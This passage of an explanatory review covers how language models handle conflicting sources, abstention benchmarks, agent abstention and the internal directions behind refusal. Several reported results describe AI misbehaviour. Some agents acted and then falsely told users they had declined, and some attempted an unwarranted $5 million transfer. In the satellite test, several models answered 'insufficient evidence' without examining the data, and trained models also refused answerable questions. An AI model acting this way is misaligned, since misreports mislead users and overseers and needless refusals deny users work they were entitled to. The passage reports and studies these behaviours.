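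The documents are equally good in both columns, but trusting them is right 73% of the time in one and 17% in the other. Always trusting the model fails in the 73% column. The better choice is whichever source is more reliable on the particular question. A model might be 95% reliable on capital cities but have no information about last week's election.

In practice, the document and the model may both be wrong. If they also give different answers to the eight questions that both get wrong in the first column, the document is right in 32 of 52 disagreements, or 62%.

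Details of a particular document can change the odds that it is right. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) gives the general rule, which is to multiply the starting odds by the strength of the evidence. In the second column, the odds are 4 to 19 against the document. Suppose it cites an official record, and such citations are ten times as common in conflicts where the document is right as in those where the model is right. The odds then become 40 to 19 in the document's favour, or 68%.

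### Thirteen methods on right and wrong contexts

Pham Van and Tran tested the argument with GRACE, a benchmark that keeps the question fixed and changes only the context, which is a set of linked facts from the database Wikidata. One version of the context contains the right answer, another lacks a necessary fact, a third replaces the right answer with a wrong one, and a fourth contains both answers. The model's own knowledge is the same in all four, so any difference in its answers must come from the context.

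They ran thirteen existing methods on two open models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Llama-3.1-8B, although some methods worked only with Llama. They used the same kind of net score as AA-Omniscience, correct answers minus wrong ones. These are the results for Qwen:

| Method | Right context | Wrong context |
|---|---|---|
| Following the context, or leaving the choice to the model | 64 to 72 | −57 to −74 |
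| Astute RAG, which starts from the model's memory | 40 | −8 |
| GenRead, which answers from memory alone | 1 | −2 |

No method did well on both. A fixed method's score changes linearly with the share of right contexts. A typical method from the top row, scoring 68 and −65, would average 1.5 if half the contexts were right, compared with 16 for Astute RAG. It would score higher than Astute RAG only if more than about two thirds of the contexts were right. A system given the actual share of right contexts could use whichever of the two methods scores higher.

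The size of a disagreement between the model and the context doesn't show which one is wrong. AdaCAD, one of the methods tested, compares the model's token probabilities with and without the context, and pushes the answer toward the context more strongly when they differ more. When the context was wrong, the average push on Llama was nearly the same whether the model had learned the right answer (0.375) or not (0.367).

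When the context was right, AdaCAD scored 66.8, the highest of any method, compared with 55.7 for Llama reading the context normally. But on 267 questions that Llama could answer from memory and that came with a wrong context, AdaCAD raised the rate of wrong answers from 19.9% to 69.7%. Most of the extra errors replaced abstentions.

### Copied sources and shared errors

The formula assumes independent errors, which is often unrealistic. Suppose three web pages give 1932 for the opening of the bridge, the model remembers 1931, and one of the two years is right. With c = 0.8 and m = 0.95, three independent pages would make 1932 about 77% likely. That is probably too low, because three separate mistakes would rarely produce the same wrong year. If two of the pages copied the third, they add no information and the chance stays at 17%, so treating all three as independent would lead the model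 to choose 1932 when 1931 is more likely.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictRAG*, use five criteria to choose a source. One is agreement with other documents, which they warn can favour a wrong majority. Removing this criterion lowered accuracy by only 2.1%, and the authority and date of a source mattered more.

No conflict appears when the model and the document share an error, as when the model learned a wrong date from the same page that the search returns. A model's repeated answers are not independent evidence either, since it can make the same mistake every time.

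Errors also tend to occur together because some subjects are hard for everyone. Suppose half the questions are easy, with c = 0.95 and m = 0.9, and half are obscure, with c = 0.65 and m = 0.3. The averages are still 0.8 and 0.6, for which the formula gives 73%. But the document is right in 68% of the one-sided conflicts on easy questions and 81% of those on obscure ones. The 73% figure is wrong for both groups, so a system needs estimates of c and m for the kind of question it is answering.

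### When a document contradicts what the model knows

A model can at least mention that its sources conflict, whichever one is right. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five recent models do this: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers started with 150 exam questions in health, economics and psychology and kept the 86 that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, a language model then wrote a convincing document supporting a wrong answer.

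In the multiple-choice test, which also used items from two older benchmarks, the models had to justify their answers briefly. Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. Models usually chose the document's answer, except on FaithEval, an older benchmark with more obviously false claims. They accepted the false psychology documents most often and flagged them least often.

Part of the problem for Gemini and the two open models was that they noted the conflict in their reasoning substantially more often than in their replies to the user. Claude noted it more often in its replies. Every model was much more likely to keep the right answer when it mentioned the conflict, but this doesn't prove that mentioning it helped, since an obvious error may make both more likely.

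Luo and colleagues then used the documents in realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often than the other models, while GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error. As the false claims became more plausible, and so harder for users to spot, the share of responses that flagged them fell from nearly all to about 25%.

The document was wrong in every one of these conflicts, but a model could not have determined that. A model that is usually right about a subject should still treat a document that contradicts it as doubtful. Flagging the disagreement is also reasonable when the document is right, because it takes one sentence and lets the user check. When given accurate documents for comparison, models flagged far fewer conflicts, but they raised some false alarms.

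### How an earlier claim changes the answer

A conversation can contain a third source, such as an answer that the user or the model gave earlier. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) studied this in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* with four open models and 709 research questions. They recorded a wrong answer that each model gave without evidence, then inserted it into a new conversation. In one version the assistant stated the answer confidently, and in another the user was certain of it and asked the model to confirm it.

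For each question, the model received the same passages with and without the claim. One set of passages was on topic but lacked the answer, so abstaining was usually the right response. The table shows the change in abstention rate, in percentage points, when the claim was added.

| Model | Confident assistant | Insistent user |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | −6.7 | +41.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | −6.7 | +21.1 |
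| Gemma 4 31B | −31.9 | −1.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −0.2 | −0.4 |

Adding one sentence that confidently claimed a wrong answer changed abstention rates by tens of points, although the evidence stayed the same. Nemotron's rate didn't change because it almost never abstained. Gemma abstained on 383 questions without the claim. With the claim, it still abstained on 190 of them but switched to the claimed wrong answer on 160.

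The rise under an insistent user is harder to interpret because that version changed both the speaker and the wording, and added a request for confirmation. The reply "I can't confirm that" counted as abstaining, so the request alone might explain much of the rise. Pagadala and colleagues also ran this analysis after seeing their main results, and describe it as exploratory.

A separate test with search tools gives some idea of how the speaker affects the model. When the user and the assistant stated the wrong answer in the same hesitant words, Qwen3.5 adopted it 7 points more often when the user stated it, and Nemotron 7 points less often. The average difference was zero, although the test measured how often models adopted the wrong answer rather than how often they abstained.

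When the passages contained the right answer, the user's confident claim lowered accuracy by no more than about two points for three of the four models. Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16.1 points, and by 32.9 when the user insisted. Insistence also lowered gpt-oss's accuracy by 12.6 points, but gpt-oss abstained more often than it agreed with the user.

### What conflict-resolution methods gain and lose

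Instructing a model to be balanced is the simplest remedy, but it had little effect when *ConflictScore* (2026) tested it with contradictory web pages on 100 topics. Detailed rules about hedging, attributing claims and noting conflicts lowered GPT-5.4 Mini's score for taking one side only from 0.513 to 0.502. Two other models also improved only slightly.

Developers can instead look for conflicts before anyone asks a question. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a system that checks each new document against those already in a collection and flags contradictions for a person to resolve. The researchers uploaded original and altered versions of 100 documents and asked 200 questions about the altered passages. The check reduced the share of questions for which the system retrieved an altered passage from 85% to 18%.

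The effect on the answers was much smaller. Accuracy was 66.5% with only the original documents, 61.0% with both the original and altered versions and no check, and 63.5% with both versions and the check. The gain from the check could be due to chance. Even without the check, the model repeated an altered fact in only 3.5% of its answers. Under one way of ranking the passages, the main effect of the contradictions was to raise the model's abstention rate from 32.0% to 42.5%.

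The simulated person in this test always chose the original version, which was always correct. In a real company, the newer version of a policy is often correct, and the person may not know which to keep. The detector also found only 67.4% of a set of real contradictions from Wikipedia.

After retrieval, Wang and colleagues' system classifies each conflict as factual, temporal or a matter of opinion. It chooses the most credible source for factual conflicts, prefers the newest for temporal ones and presents all the views on matters of opinion. Its accuracy was 5.3 to 6.1 points higher than the best alternative's on three tests. On the test with artificially inserted conflicts, the gain fell to 3.7 points after a cautious correction for the possibility that the judge favored the system's neat format.

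When a document contradicts the model's own answer, however, this system always defers to the document. That would be wrong in 83% of the one-sided conflicts in the second column of the reliability table. The system answered 76.6% of the questions without a conflict correctly, but there is no comparable figure for competing systems, so it isn't clear whether it reduces accuracy when the documents agree.

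In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) present TCR, a method that estimates whether a document fits the question, whether it is factually consistent, and whether the model could answer without it. They report that TCR lowers by 29.3 points the rate at which misleading documents override the model's correct knowledge. But on one test, the measure they label as this rate rises from 19.5 to 61.9, although they state that lower is better. They may have labelled the measure the wrong way round, but the published figures contradict the claim.

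In Pham Van and Tran's comparison on GRACE, Llama scored 17.0 overall with TCR and 27.5 when reading the context normally. AdaCAD and two similar methods scored lower than TCR, so a developer working with a collection like GRACE would have done better to use none of the four.

Pham Van and Tran's system prompts the model in six separate runs to write down relevant facts from memory, and estimates how reliable each one is. It then compares the document's answer with the model's and either chooses one or abstains. The user supplies an estimate of how often the documents are right.

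With Qwen, this raised the score on wrong contexts from −63.9 to 17.9. When the user's estimate matched the true share of correct contexts, the system beat the best fixed method by 21 to 26 points in mixtures where at most half the contexts were correct. The advantage disappeared when nearly all of them were correct, but the system never did significantly worse than the best fixed method. With a good estimate, it therefore seems to lose little when the document is correct. A law firm could make a good estimate by checking a sample of its files, but someone searching the open web would mostly be guessing.

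The system also had an advantage on GRACE because Pham Van and Tran trained it on similar questions. On an outside test where 89% of the documents contained altered facts, it outscored most competing methods. With Llama, however, it scored −29.1, while GenRead scored −9.5 by ignoring the documents and abstaining on 62% of the questions. Consulting the model's own knowledge helps only when that knowledge is adequate. On housing-law questions that Qwen usually got wrong from memory, the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for Qwen reading the documents normally.

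### Live search

Most of this evidence comes from tests on documents that researchers had already chosen. Khatri and colleagues used stored Google results, even for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Luo and colleagues wrote their own false documents. The February 2026 audit of news chatbots did use live search, but nobody counted how many of its questions had conflicting sources. There is little evidence yet about how late-2026 models handle known conflicts on the live web. They might do better there because they can search again to settle a disagreement, or worse because they may never open the page that would reveal it.

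Search tests by Pagadala and colleagues suggest that unopened pages are a real problem, although the tests used a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. When the researchers put a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron opened a page that settled the question in only 36% to 46% of runs. In 19 of the 51 runs where Nemotron received the decisive passage directly, it kept searching until it reached its limit and gave no answer.

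## Questions that should not be answered

A question can have one clear meaning and no conflicting sources and still call for abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues sort the questions in AbstentionBench into six scenarios. One is unclear intent, which covers ambiguous questions. These are the other five:

| Case | Why a definite answer is wrong | Example | A good reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | Nobody knows it | Who will win the 2050 World Cup? | Explain that nobody can know yet |
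| Missing context | A necessary fact is absent | "How many apples are left?", without the rest of the problem | Ask for the missing numbers |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds? | Point out that leopards have no wings |
| Stale knowledge | The answer may have changed since training | Who is the country's prime minister? | Search, or give the last known answer and its date |
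| Subjective question | The answer depends on taste or values | Is this painting beautiful? | Say that opinions differ, and why |

A question is underspecified when it lacks the context needed to answer it, such as the details that would settle the dose of the dog's medicine. A question about the result of a match that nobody has played is different, because no added detail would make it answerable.

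People fairly often ask questions that should not be answered, at least when they are asking robots. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, had 50 people write 500 questions about videos of indoor spaces, and 32.4% of the questions lacked something needed for an answer.

### Hard cases

A question with a false premise can still have a useful answer. Someone who asks when Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity has one detail wrong. The best reply is that he won the 1921 prize, mainly for his work on the photoelectric effect. AbstentionBench defines abstention so broadly that it scores this reply no higher than a bare refusal. The leopard question is different because correcting its premise leaves no question to answer.

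A model should correct a question's premise only if its information shows that the premise is false. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with Minecraft, a video game that keeps getting new items. It gave models passages from a March 2025 copy of the game's wiki and asked about items added to the wiki later. One question asks how many armor points a horse gets from copper horse armor. The answer is four, but the old pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor.

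Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages didn't contain the answer and that answering would require knowing whether copper horse armor existed. Llama 3.3 70B, answering without the wiki, made up the number eight. Qwen3 32B replied that the armor was not a recognized item and would therefore give zero points.

Thakur and colleagues call the last reply a premise denial. They count it as an error even when the denial is true, because the model could not have known that. AbstentionBench's judge might have credited it, since it is instructed to give credit for questioning a premise. The stricter rule makes sense for anything that can change after a model's training ends, such as the items in a game or the books a novelist has published. It matters less for fixed facts, such as leopards not having wings.

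Stale knowledge is hard to score for a similar reason. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the 28 October and 18 December 2024 versions of FreshQA, a regularly updated set of questions about current facts, and labelled a question unanswerable if its answer had changed in between. But a model can't identify which facts changed in those seven weeks. A careful model would add a warning about its training date to every such answer, and the scoring could treat that as over-abstention wherever the answer had stayed the same.

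Labels that mark an answer as unknown can also become outdated. For example, one AbstentionBench dataset includes unsolved problems, which somebody may later solve.

Subjective questions are the hardest to classify as ones that should or should not be answered. People in Wu and colleagues' test abstained on 91% of the questions that called for it, but on only 75% of those about preferences. Someone who calls a painting beautiful hasn't made a factual mistake, and a user who asks which of two films to watch usually wants a recommendation.

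### AbstentionBench

AbstentionBench came out in June 2025. It tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so its scores don't describe current models, but many later studies build on its findings.

Kirichenko and colleagues searched the research literature, examined 82 candidate datasets and kept 16. They made three more by taking mathematics and science problems and deleting everything before the final question. A collection of unanswerable arithmetic problems brought the total to 20 datasets. They tested 20 models, but eight of these were base models or checkpoints from a single training project. These are the average results for the other twelve:

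| Model | Abstention recall | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67% | 77% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 66% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 63% | 69% |
| OLMo 7B | 54% | 56% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B (reasoning) | 46% | 81% |
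| s1.1 32B (reasoning) | 43% | 80% |

The averages don't show how widely results differed between datasets. Models were almost perfect on Known Unknowns, which includes questions about future events and unsolved problems, but they almost never abstained on MediQ, a set of medical questions from which the researchers had removed all information about the patient.

The wording of a question about the future usually shows that nobody knows the answer. A medical question that lacks the patient's details can still look like an ordinary exam question, and MediQ's multiple-choice format probably made models even more likely to give a definite answer. In a real clinic, answering without those details is a much more serious failure than answering an unanswerable question about the future.

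Over-abstention was rare. On most datasets, abstention precision was close to 100% for most models.

Model size made almost no difference to abstention. Llama 3.1 405B has about 50 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B, but its abstention recall was only two points higher. More accurate models weren't reliably better at abstaining either. They were better on arithmetic problems with missing context, but on FreshQA they abstained less often when they should have.

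Later work largely supports the finding about size. Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models, including recent ones, on 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable Minecraft questions. Larger models answered more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.60, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention. The result for release date changes if denying a question's premise counts as abstaining, so newer models may differ from older ones mainly in how they fail.

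*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to abstain and compared it with three leading commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The small model had higher precision and a higher F1 score on questions with unknown answers, but it was much less accurate on FreshQA, which requires knowledge of recent facts.

### What each stage of training changed

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a set of models built on Llama 3.1 whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. These are the average results at two sizes:

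| Checkpoint | 8B recall | 8B accuracy | 70B recall | 70B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| After imitating good responses | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| After training on preferences | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| After rewards for checkable answers | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

Training on preferences raised recall by ten points at both model sizes. Training with rewards for checkable answers then lowered it by one or two points. This drop is much smaller than the earlier gains, though Kirichenko and colleagues treat it as a warning about reward training.

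The gains did not extend to questions with missing context. The 8B model's recall on these fell sharply when it was trained to imitate good responses, and was still below the base model's at the end of training. Some of the improvement on other kinds of questions may also be due to practice, because Tülu's training data included examples from CoCoNot, one of the benchmark's 20 datasets.

Training data and methods seem to matter more than size. Meta's assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B had a recall of 66%, compared with 51% for the finished Tülu model built on the same base.

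### Reasoning and abstention

The largest drop in recall was between two ordinary assistants and the reasoning models that developers made from them. Recall fell from 66% for Llama 3.3 70B to 46% for DeepSeek R1 Distill, and from 71% for Qwen 2.5 32B to 43% for s1.1. Kirichenko and colleagues describe this as an average drop of 24%, but it is 24 percentage points, or about 35% of the original assistants' correct abstentions.

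The reasoning models also abstained less on mathematics and science, the subjects they had been trained for. They often made up the missing number and then solved the problem. When s1.1 was allowed up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but it correctly abstained no more often on one arithmetic dataset and less often on another.

Two pairs of models are too few to show that reasoning always has this effect, and o1's results give reason to doubt that it does. Its recall was about the same as that of the ordinary assistants. On science questions with missing context, recall was 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high, so more reasoning did not consistently lower it.

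Thakur and colleagues have a better comparison because they tested 13 models with reasoning on and off. Without retrieval, turning reasoning on significantly lowered correct abstention in eight models, by 14 points on average, and significantly raised it in none. Most of the lost abstentions became premise denials, such as "this item does not exist". These denials still mislead the user, but the measured effect of reasoning would be different if they counted as correct. With retrieval, the effect varied by model.

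Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. Their prompt described when a model should abstain, stated when its knowledge ended and discouraged guessing. It raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models without much loss of precision.

They doubt that this fixes the models' inability to reason about uncertainty. But the gain, like the one from the stricter prompt that Madhusudhan and colleagues tried, suggests that the models could already recognize some of these questions.

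### When more searching makes abstention worse

Retrieval can show a model that its information is incomplete. In 38 of the 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting in the Minecraft test, models correctly declined to answer significantly more often when given five passages from the wiki.

Letting a model request up to two more rounds of passages undid part of this gain. Correct abstention fell significantly in 30 of the 40 combinations, while average accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Rewriting the search query and reordering the results by relevance also lowered correct abstention in all 12 models that Thakur and colleagues tested this way.

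Related text can apparently lead a model to answer a question even when the text lacks the necessary fact. Each question came with a short story, such as a player riding a horse toward a fence, and the search often returned pages about the story that didn't contain the missing fact. When Thakur and colleagues removed the stories, all ten models they retested abstained correctly more often. Giving a company assistant more loosely relevant documents may therefore increase the number of unsupported answers it produces.

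### When an agent should not act

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task, such as booking travel or editing files. If it acts when it shouldn't, a later apology may not repair the damage. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents told to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Some cancel first, then discover that no suitable seat exists, leaving the traveller without a flight.

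In this evaluation, an agent gets credit for abstaining only if it withholds the critical action and explicitly refuses or asks for clarification. Some tasks require only a report, so there is no action to withhold. For these, a model judge decides whether the agent declined.

The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and abstain from the other. The two tasks differ in a single detail of the instruction, the environment or the tools. For example, an agent has to summarize a policy document after confirming that the approved version is from 2024. In the task it should abstain from, the file's label gives 2024 but the official registry gives 2025.

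An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. One that acts at random with probability *p* passes a pair with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

Seventeen models from 2024 to spring 2026 passed 45.7% of the pairs on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average depended heavily on the reason for abstaining:

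| Reason not to act | Examples | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate tools | No suitable tool, or a tool that fails | 61% |
| Disproportionate consequences | A high-stakes action, or a risk that emerges during the task | 46% |
| Missing or unclear information | A missing detail, an ambiguous action or conflicting evidence | 40% |
| Contradictory instructions | Two requirements that the agent can't satisfy together | 33% |

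Conflicting evidence was the hardest single scenario, at 28%. An agent notices a conflict only if it compares two pieces of information, whereas an error message from a broken tool is hard to miss.

Most models were better at acting than at abstaining. They completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and correctly abstained from 59.1% of the others. If the two abilities were independent, a typical agent would handle both versions of a task correctly in about 48% of the pairs (0.806 × 0.591), which is close to the actual 45.7%. An agent's ability to do a task therefore barely predicts whether it will recognize the version it shouldn't do.

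The two leaders reached almost the same score in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have and abstained correctly from 65.4% of the others. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 76.5% and abstained correctly from 79.0%, and was the only model that abstained more accurately than it acted.

On the tasks that called for abstention, agents did the right thing in 59.9% of runs. In another 17.8%, they took no critical action but didn't tell the user that anything was wrong. They went ahead without objection in 19.7%. In the remaining 2.6%, or 115 runs, they acted and then told the user that they had declined. These cases are the most dangerous because the user has no reason to check.

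Counting the silent stops as failures is reasonable when evaluating a product, since a user may assume the task is finished, but it overstates the harm the agents did. If silent stops counted as successes, the rate would be about 78%.

In a simulated task where they should have abstained, three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only an insufficient balance stopped them. Agents were no more cautious when a task would change something than when it only required a report. In tasks where the problem emerged partway through, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had returned the relevant information.

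Language models generated all the tasks and environments, and each agent attempted each task only once. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and judged 94% to 98% of them well designed, so poorly designed tasks probably explain only a small part of the failures.

### Too many abstentions on satellite images

Newer agents can make the opposite error. *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) gives agents up to four decades of raw satellite data for a site and asks how the land has changed. Of the 238 questions, 153 require calculations from the data, such as the trend in a lake's area. Another 73 are recognition questions, which ask what is on the ground or what happened there, such as whether a fire burned the area. The other 12 concern periods with too few clear observations to support a conclusion.

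Agents could answer "insufficient evidence" to any question. Twelve models attempted every question three times, so each had 219 runs on recognition questions and 36 on questions without enough evidence. The share of wrong or unfinished runs below is 100% minus the published rates for correct answers and abstentions.

| Model | Recognition: correct | Recognition: wrong or unfinished | Recognition: abstained | Insufficient evidence: abstained |
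|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0% | 11.8% | 4.2% | 35 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 83.6% | 11.8% | 4.6% | 35 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 79.9% | 15.1% | 5.0% | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.9% | 30.1% | 0.0% | 5 of 36 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.0% | 2.3% | 29.7% | 36 of 36 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 66.7% | 31.9% | 1.4% | 33 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.7% | 0.5% | 38.8% | 36 of 36 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 53.9% | 3.2% | 42.9% | 36 of 36 |
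| Kimi K2.5 | 51.1% | 44.8% | 4.1% | 20 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 45.2% | 22.8% | 32.0% | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.0% | 22.8% | 40.2% | 33 of 36 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 29.2% | 31.1% | 39.7% | 33 of 36 |

Ten of the twelve models abstained in at least 30 of the 36 runs where the evidence was insufficient. That is far better than results on most of AbstentionBench, but the tests are not equivalent. The satellite test explicitly offers abstention as an answer, and an agent can often tell that the evidence is insufficient by counting the clear images. Twelve questions are also a small sample.

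GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra never gave a definite answer when the evidence was insufficient, but they also abstained on 30% to 43% of the recognition questions, all of which had answers. Across all the answerable questions, including the calculations, abstentions made up 61% to 70% of these three models' errors, compared with 12% to 15% for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

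The questions were within these models' abilities. On the recognition questions that required mapping a change from images, the models were right in 85% to 98% of the runs in which they answered. They may have answered the easier questions, but another model could often answer the ones they declined. GPT-6 Astra declined 25 recognition questions in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time.

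The three models also stopped early. When they abstained on a recognition question, they had typically made only two or three tool calls and had usually not looked at an image. In those cases, "insufficient evidence" was a false statement about the satellite record. A user could conclude that the data can't show whether a forest burned, when the agent had not done the analysis.

The more cautious GPT-6.1 Sol gave about 9.5 fewer wrong or unfinished answers per 100 recognition questions than GPT-6 Sol, but also 15.6 fewer correct ones. If an abstention is worth nothing, the newer model is the better choice only when avoiding a wrong answer is worth more than about 1.6 times as much as getting a right one. That could easily be true for an insurance claim, but probably not for a first look at hundreds of sites.

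A higher answering threshold explains only part of the difference. GPT-6 Sol abstained in 97% of the runs with insufficient evidence and 4.6% of the recognition runs, for an AUROC of about 0.96. GPT-6 Astra abstained in 100% and 38.8% respectively, for an AUROC of 0.81, so it was worse at separating the two kinds of question.

For some models, the main error on some tasks has shifted from answering without enough evidence to abstaining on answerable questions. This has not happened with every model or task. Gemini 3 Flash gave a definite answer in 31 of the 36 runs without enough evidence and never abstained on an answerable question. In Wilcox and colleagues' Arctic test, models from the same year differed widely in how often they abstained. Even the three cautious GPT models abstained on no more than 2% of the satellite questions that required only calculation.

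Training can also make a small model decline questions it could answer. Pan and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer on questions beyond its knowledge. Unnecessary refusals lowered its accuracy on Known Unknowns to 69.6%, compared with more than 87% for the same model trained in other ways.

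## Safety refusals and admissions of ignorance

A safety refusal depends on what is allowed, while an admission of ignorance depends on what information is available to the model. The two can look the same to the user because either reply may begin with "I'm sorry, but I can't."

One way to tell a safety refusal from an admission of ignorance is to check whether giving the user permission would change the right reply. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions a program that gives verified life scientists access to Anthropic's models with looser biology safeguards. A verified scientist may get an answer that the public doesn't, although the model has the same information about biology in both cases. Permission wouldn't help someone who asks who will win the 2050 World Cup, because the result can't be known yet.

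### Requests with both problems

The question "How many bananas would it take to build a nuclear bomb?" has a false premise, although it sounds dangerous. Bananas are very slightly radioactive, but no number of them would make a bomb. The best reply explains this. A safety refusal would mislead the user by suggesting that a number exists and the model is withholding it.

Researchers might not agree on how to score a good reply that corrects a false premise. AbstentionBench counts it as abstention. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of why models refuse harmless requests, gave its human raters instructions that would probably count it as compliance, because the reply addresses what the user wanted to know despite the mistaken assumption.

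*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses requests such as "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" If the target is invented, there is no number to find. If the target is a real private person, the model should protect their privacy. A model that doesn't recognize the name can't tell which reason for declining applies, so an honest reply might mention both.

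A model that is right to decline can still be wrong about the reason it gives. If it can explain how to pick a lock but replies "I don't know how", it has made a false statement. If it cites a policy when it lacks the answer, the user may go looking for a less restricted model that doesn't have the answer either.

### Matched questions and internal directions

Safety refusals and admissions of ignorance could still come from the same process inside a model. To investigate this, researchers look at activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes as it reads a question. They average the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, then subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a direction that points from the typical harmless request to the typical harmful one. The same method gives a direction for ambiguity or missing knowledge.

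Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. If declining were a single decision, the directions for harm and missing knowledge should have a cosine similarity close to 1.

Itai and colleagues computed directions for ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm, using 64 matched pairs of questions for each. Like the two *Casino Royale* questions, the questions in a pair share a template and differ only in the phrase that makes one of them a question the model should decline. Earlier researchers had often compared harmful and harmless requests from unrelated datasets, so their directions could also reflect differences in topic or style.

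The researchers then added each direction to the activations of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as it answered 128 new pairs per category. They measured how often it abstained when it should and when it shouldn't. At some middle layers, adding the matching direction made the model abstain more often on ambiguous questions and questions about invented things. For example, one question asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance. The model had confidently answered "1940", but with the ambiguity direction added, it asked which bill the user meant.

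Adding a direction also increased unnecessary abstention in all three categories, so part of the effect was a higher threshold for answering. Random directions of the same size had no clear effect. The model already declined every harmful request, so the test could not show an increase in refusals of those requests.

Changing activations along the ambiguity direction also affected abstention on missing-knowledge questions, but not on harmful requests. Changing them along the harm or missing-knowledge direction affected abstention in both of the other categories. For example, the model at first didn't recognize a film character called Susie Trenton, but after a change along the harm direction, it invented an actress who had played her.

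The directions overlapped only slightly. At the layers where they had the most effect, the cosine was 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. Even for the closest pair, less than 4% of one direction's squared length (0.19 squared) lies along the other. The overlap is still unlikely to be chance, because random directions in this model usually have cosines within about 0.02 of zero.

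These results come from English questions put to two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Itai and colleagues built the test pairs the same way as the pairs they used to find the directions, so the effects may be weaker on ordinary questions. The questions about missing knowledge all used invented names, and a model might process a real fact it never learned in quite a different way.

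### Why estimates of the overlap differ

Son and colleagues found a much larger overlap. They built 213 sets of four prompts. Every set had a missing-knowledge request, a harmful request and an answerable version of each, all on one topic and in similar words. They tested three models before and after extra training in declining requests.

Other researchers found almost none. Aaliyan's *Two Refusals or One* compared directions for harm and missing knowledge across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Du and Hu's *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) studied 11 models with up to 70 billion parameters, using mathematics and code questions that have no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540°.

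| Study | Compared with harmful requests | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Missing knowledge, with matched topics and wording | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Itai and colleagues | Missing knowledge (invented names) | 0.19 |
| Itai and colleagues | Ambiguity | 0.09 |
| Du and Hu | Impossible mathematics and code | 0.09 on average |
| Aaliyan | Missing knowledge | 0.05 on average |

The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Son and colleagues kept a set of four requests only if all six versions of their models declined the two they should decline and answered the other two. Their directions may therefore partly capture that the model is about to refuse, whatever the reason. Du and Hu's models often answered the impossible questions and almost never gave a plain refusal, so Du and Hu's direction captures the defect in the question instead.

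Son and colleagues' missing-knowledge requests also covered sensitive subjects, such as personal data and cybersecurity, which could have triggered some of the same caution as the harmful requests. The results also depend on the choice of measurement. Son and colleagues report the cosine from the layer where it is highest, while Aaliyan reports an average over layers. Du and Hu first removed features that answerable questions have in common, such as topic and format. Without that step, their average rises to 0.24.

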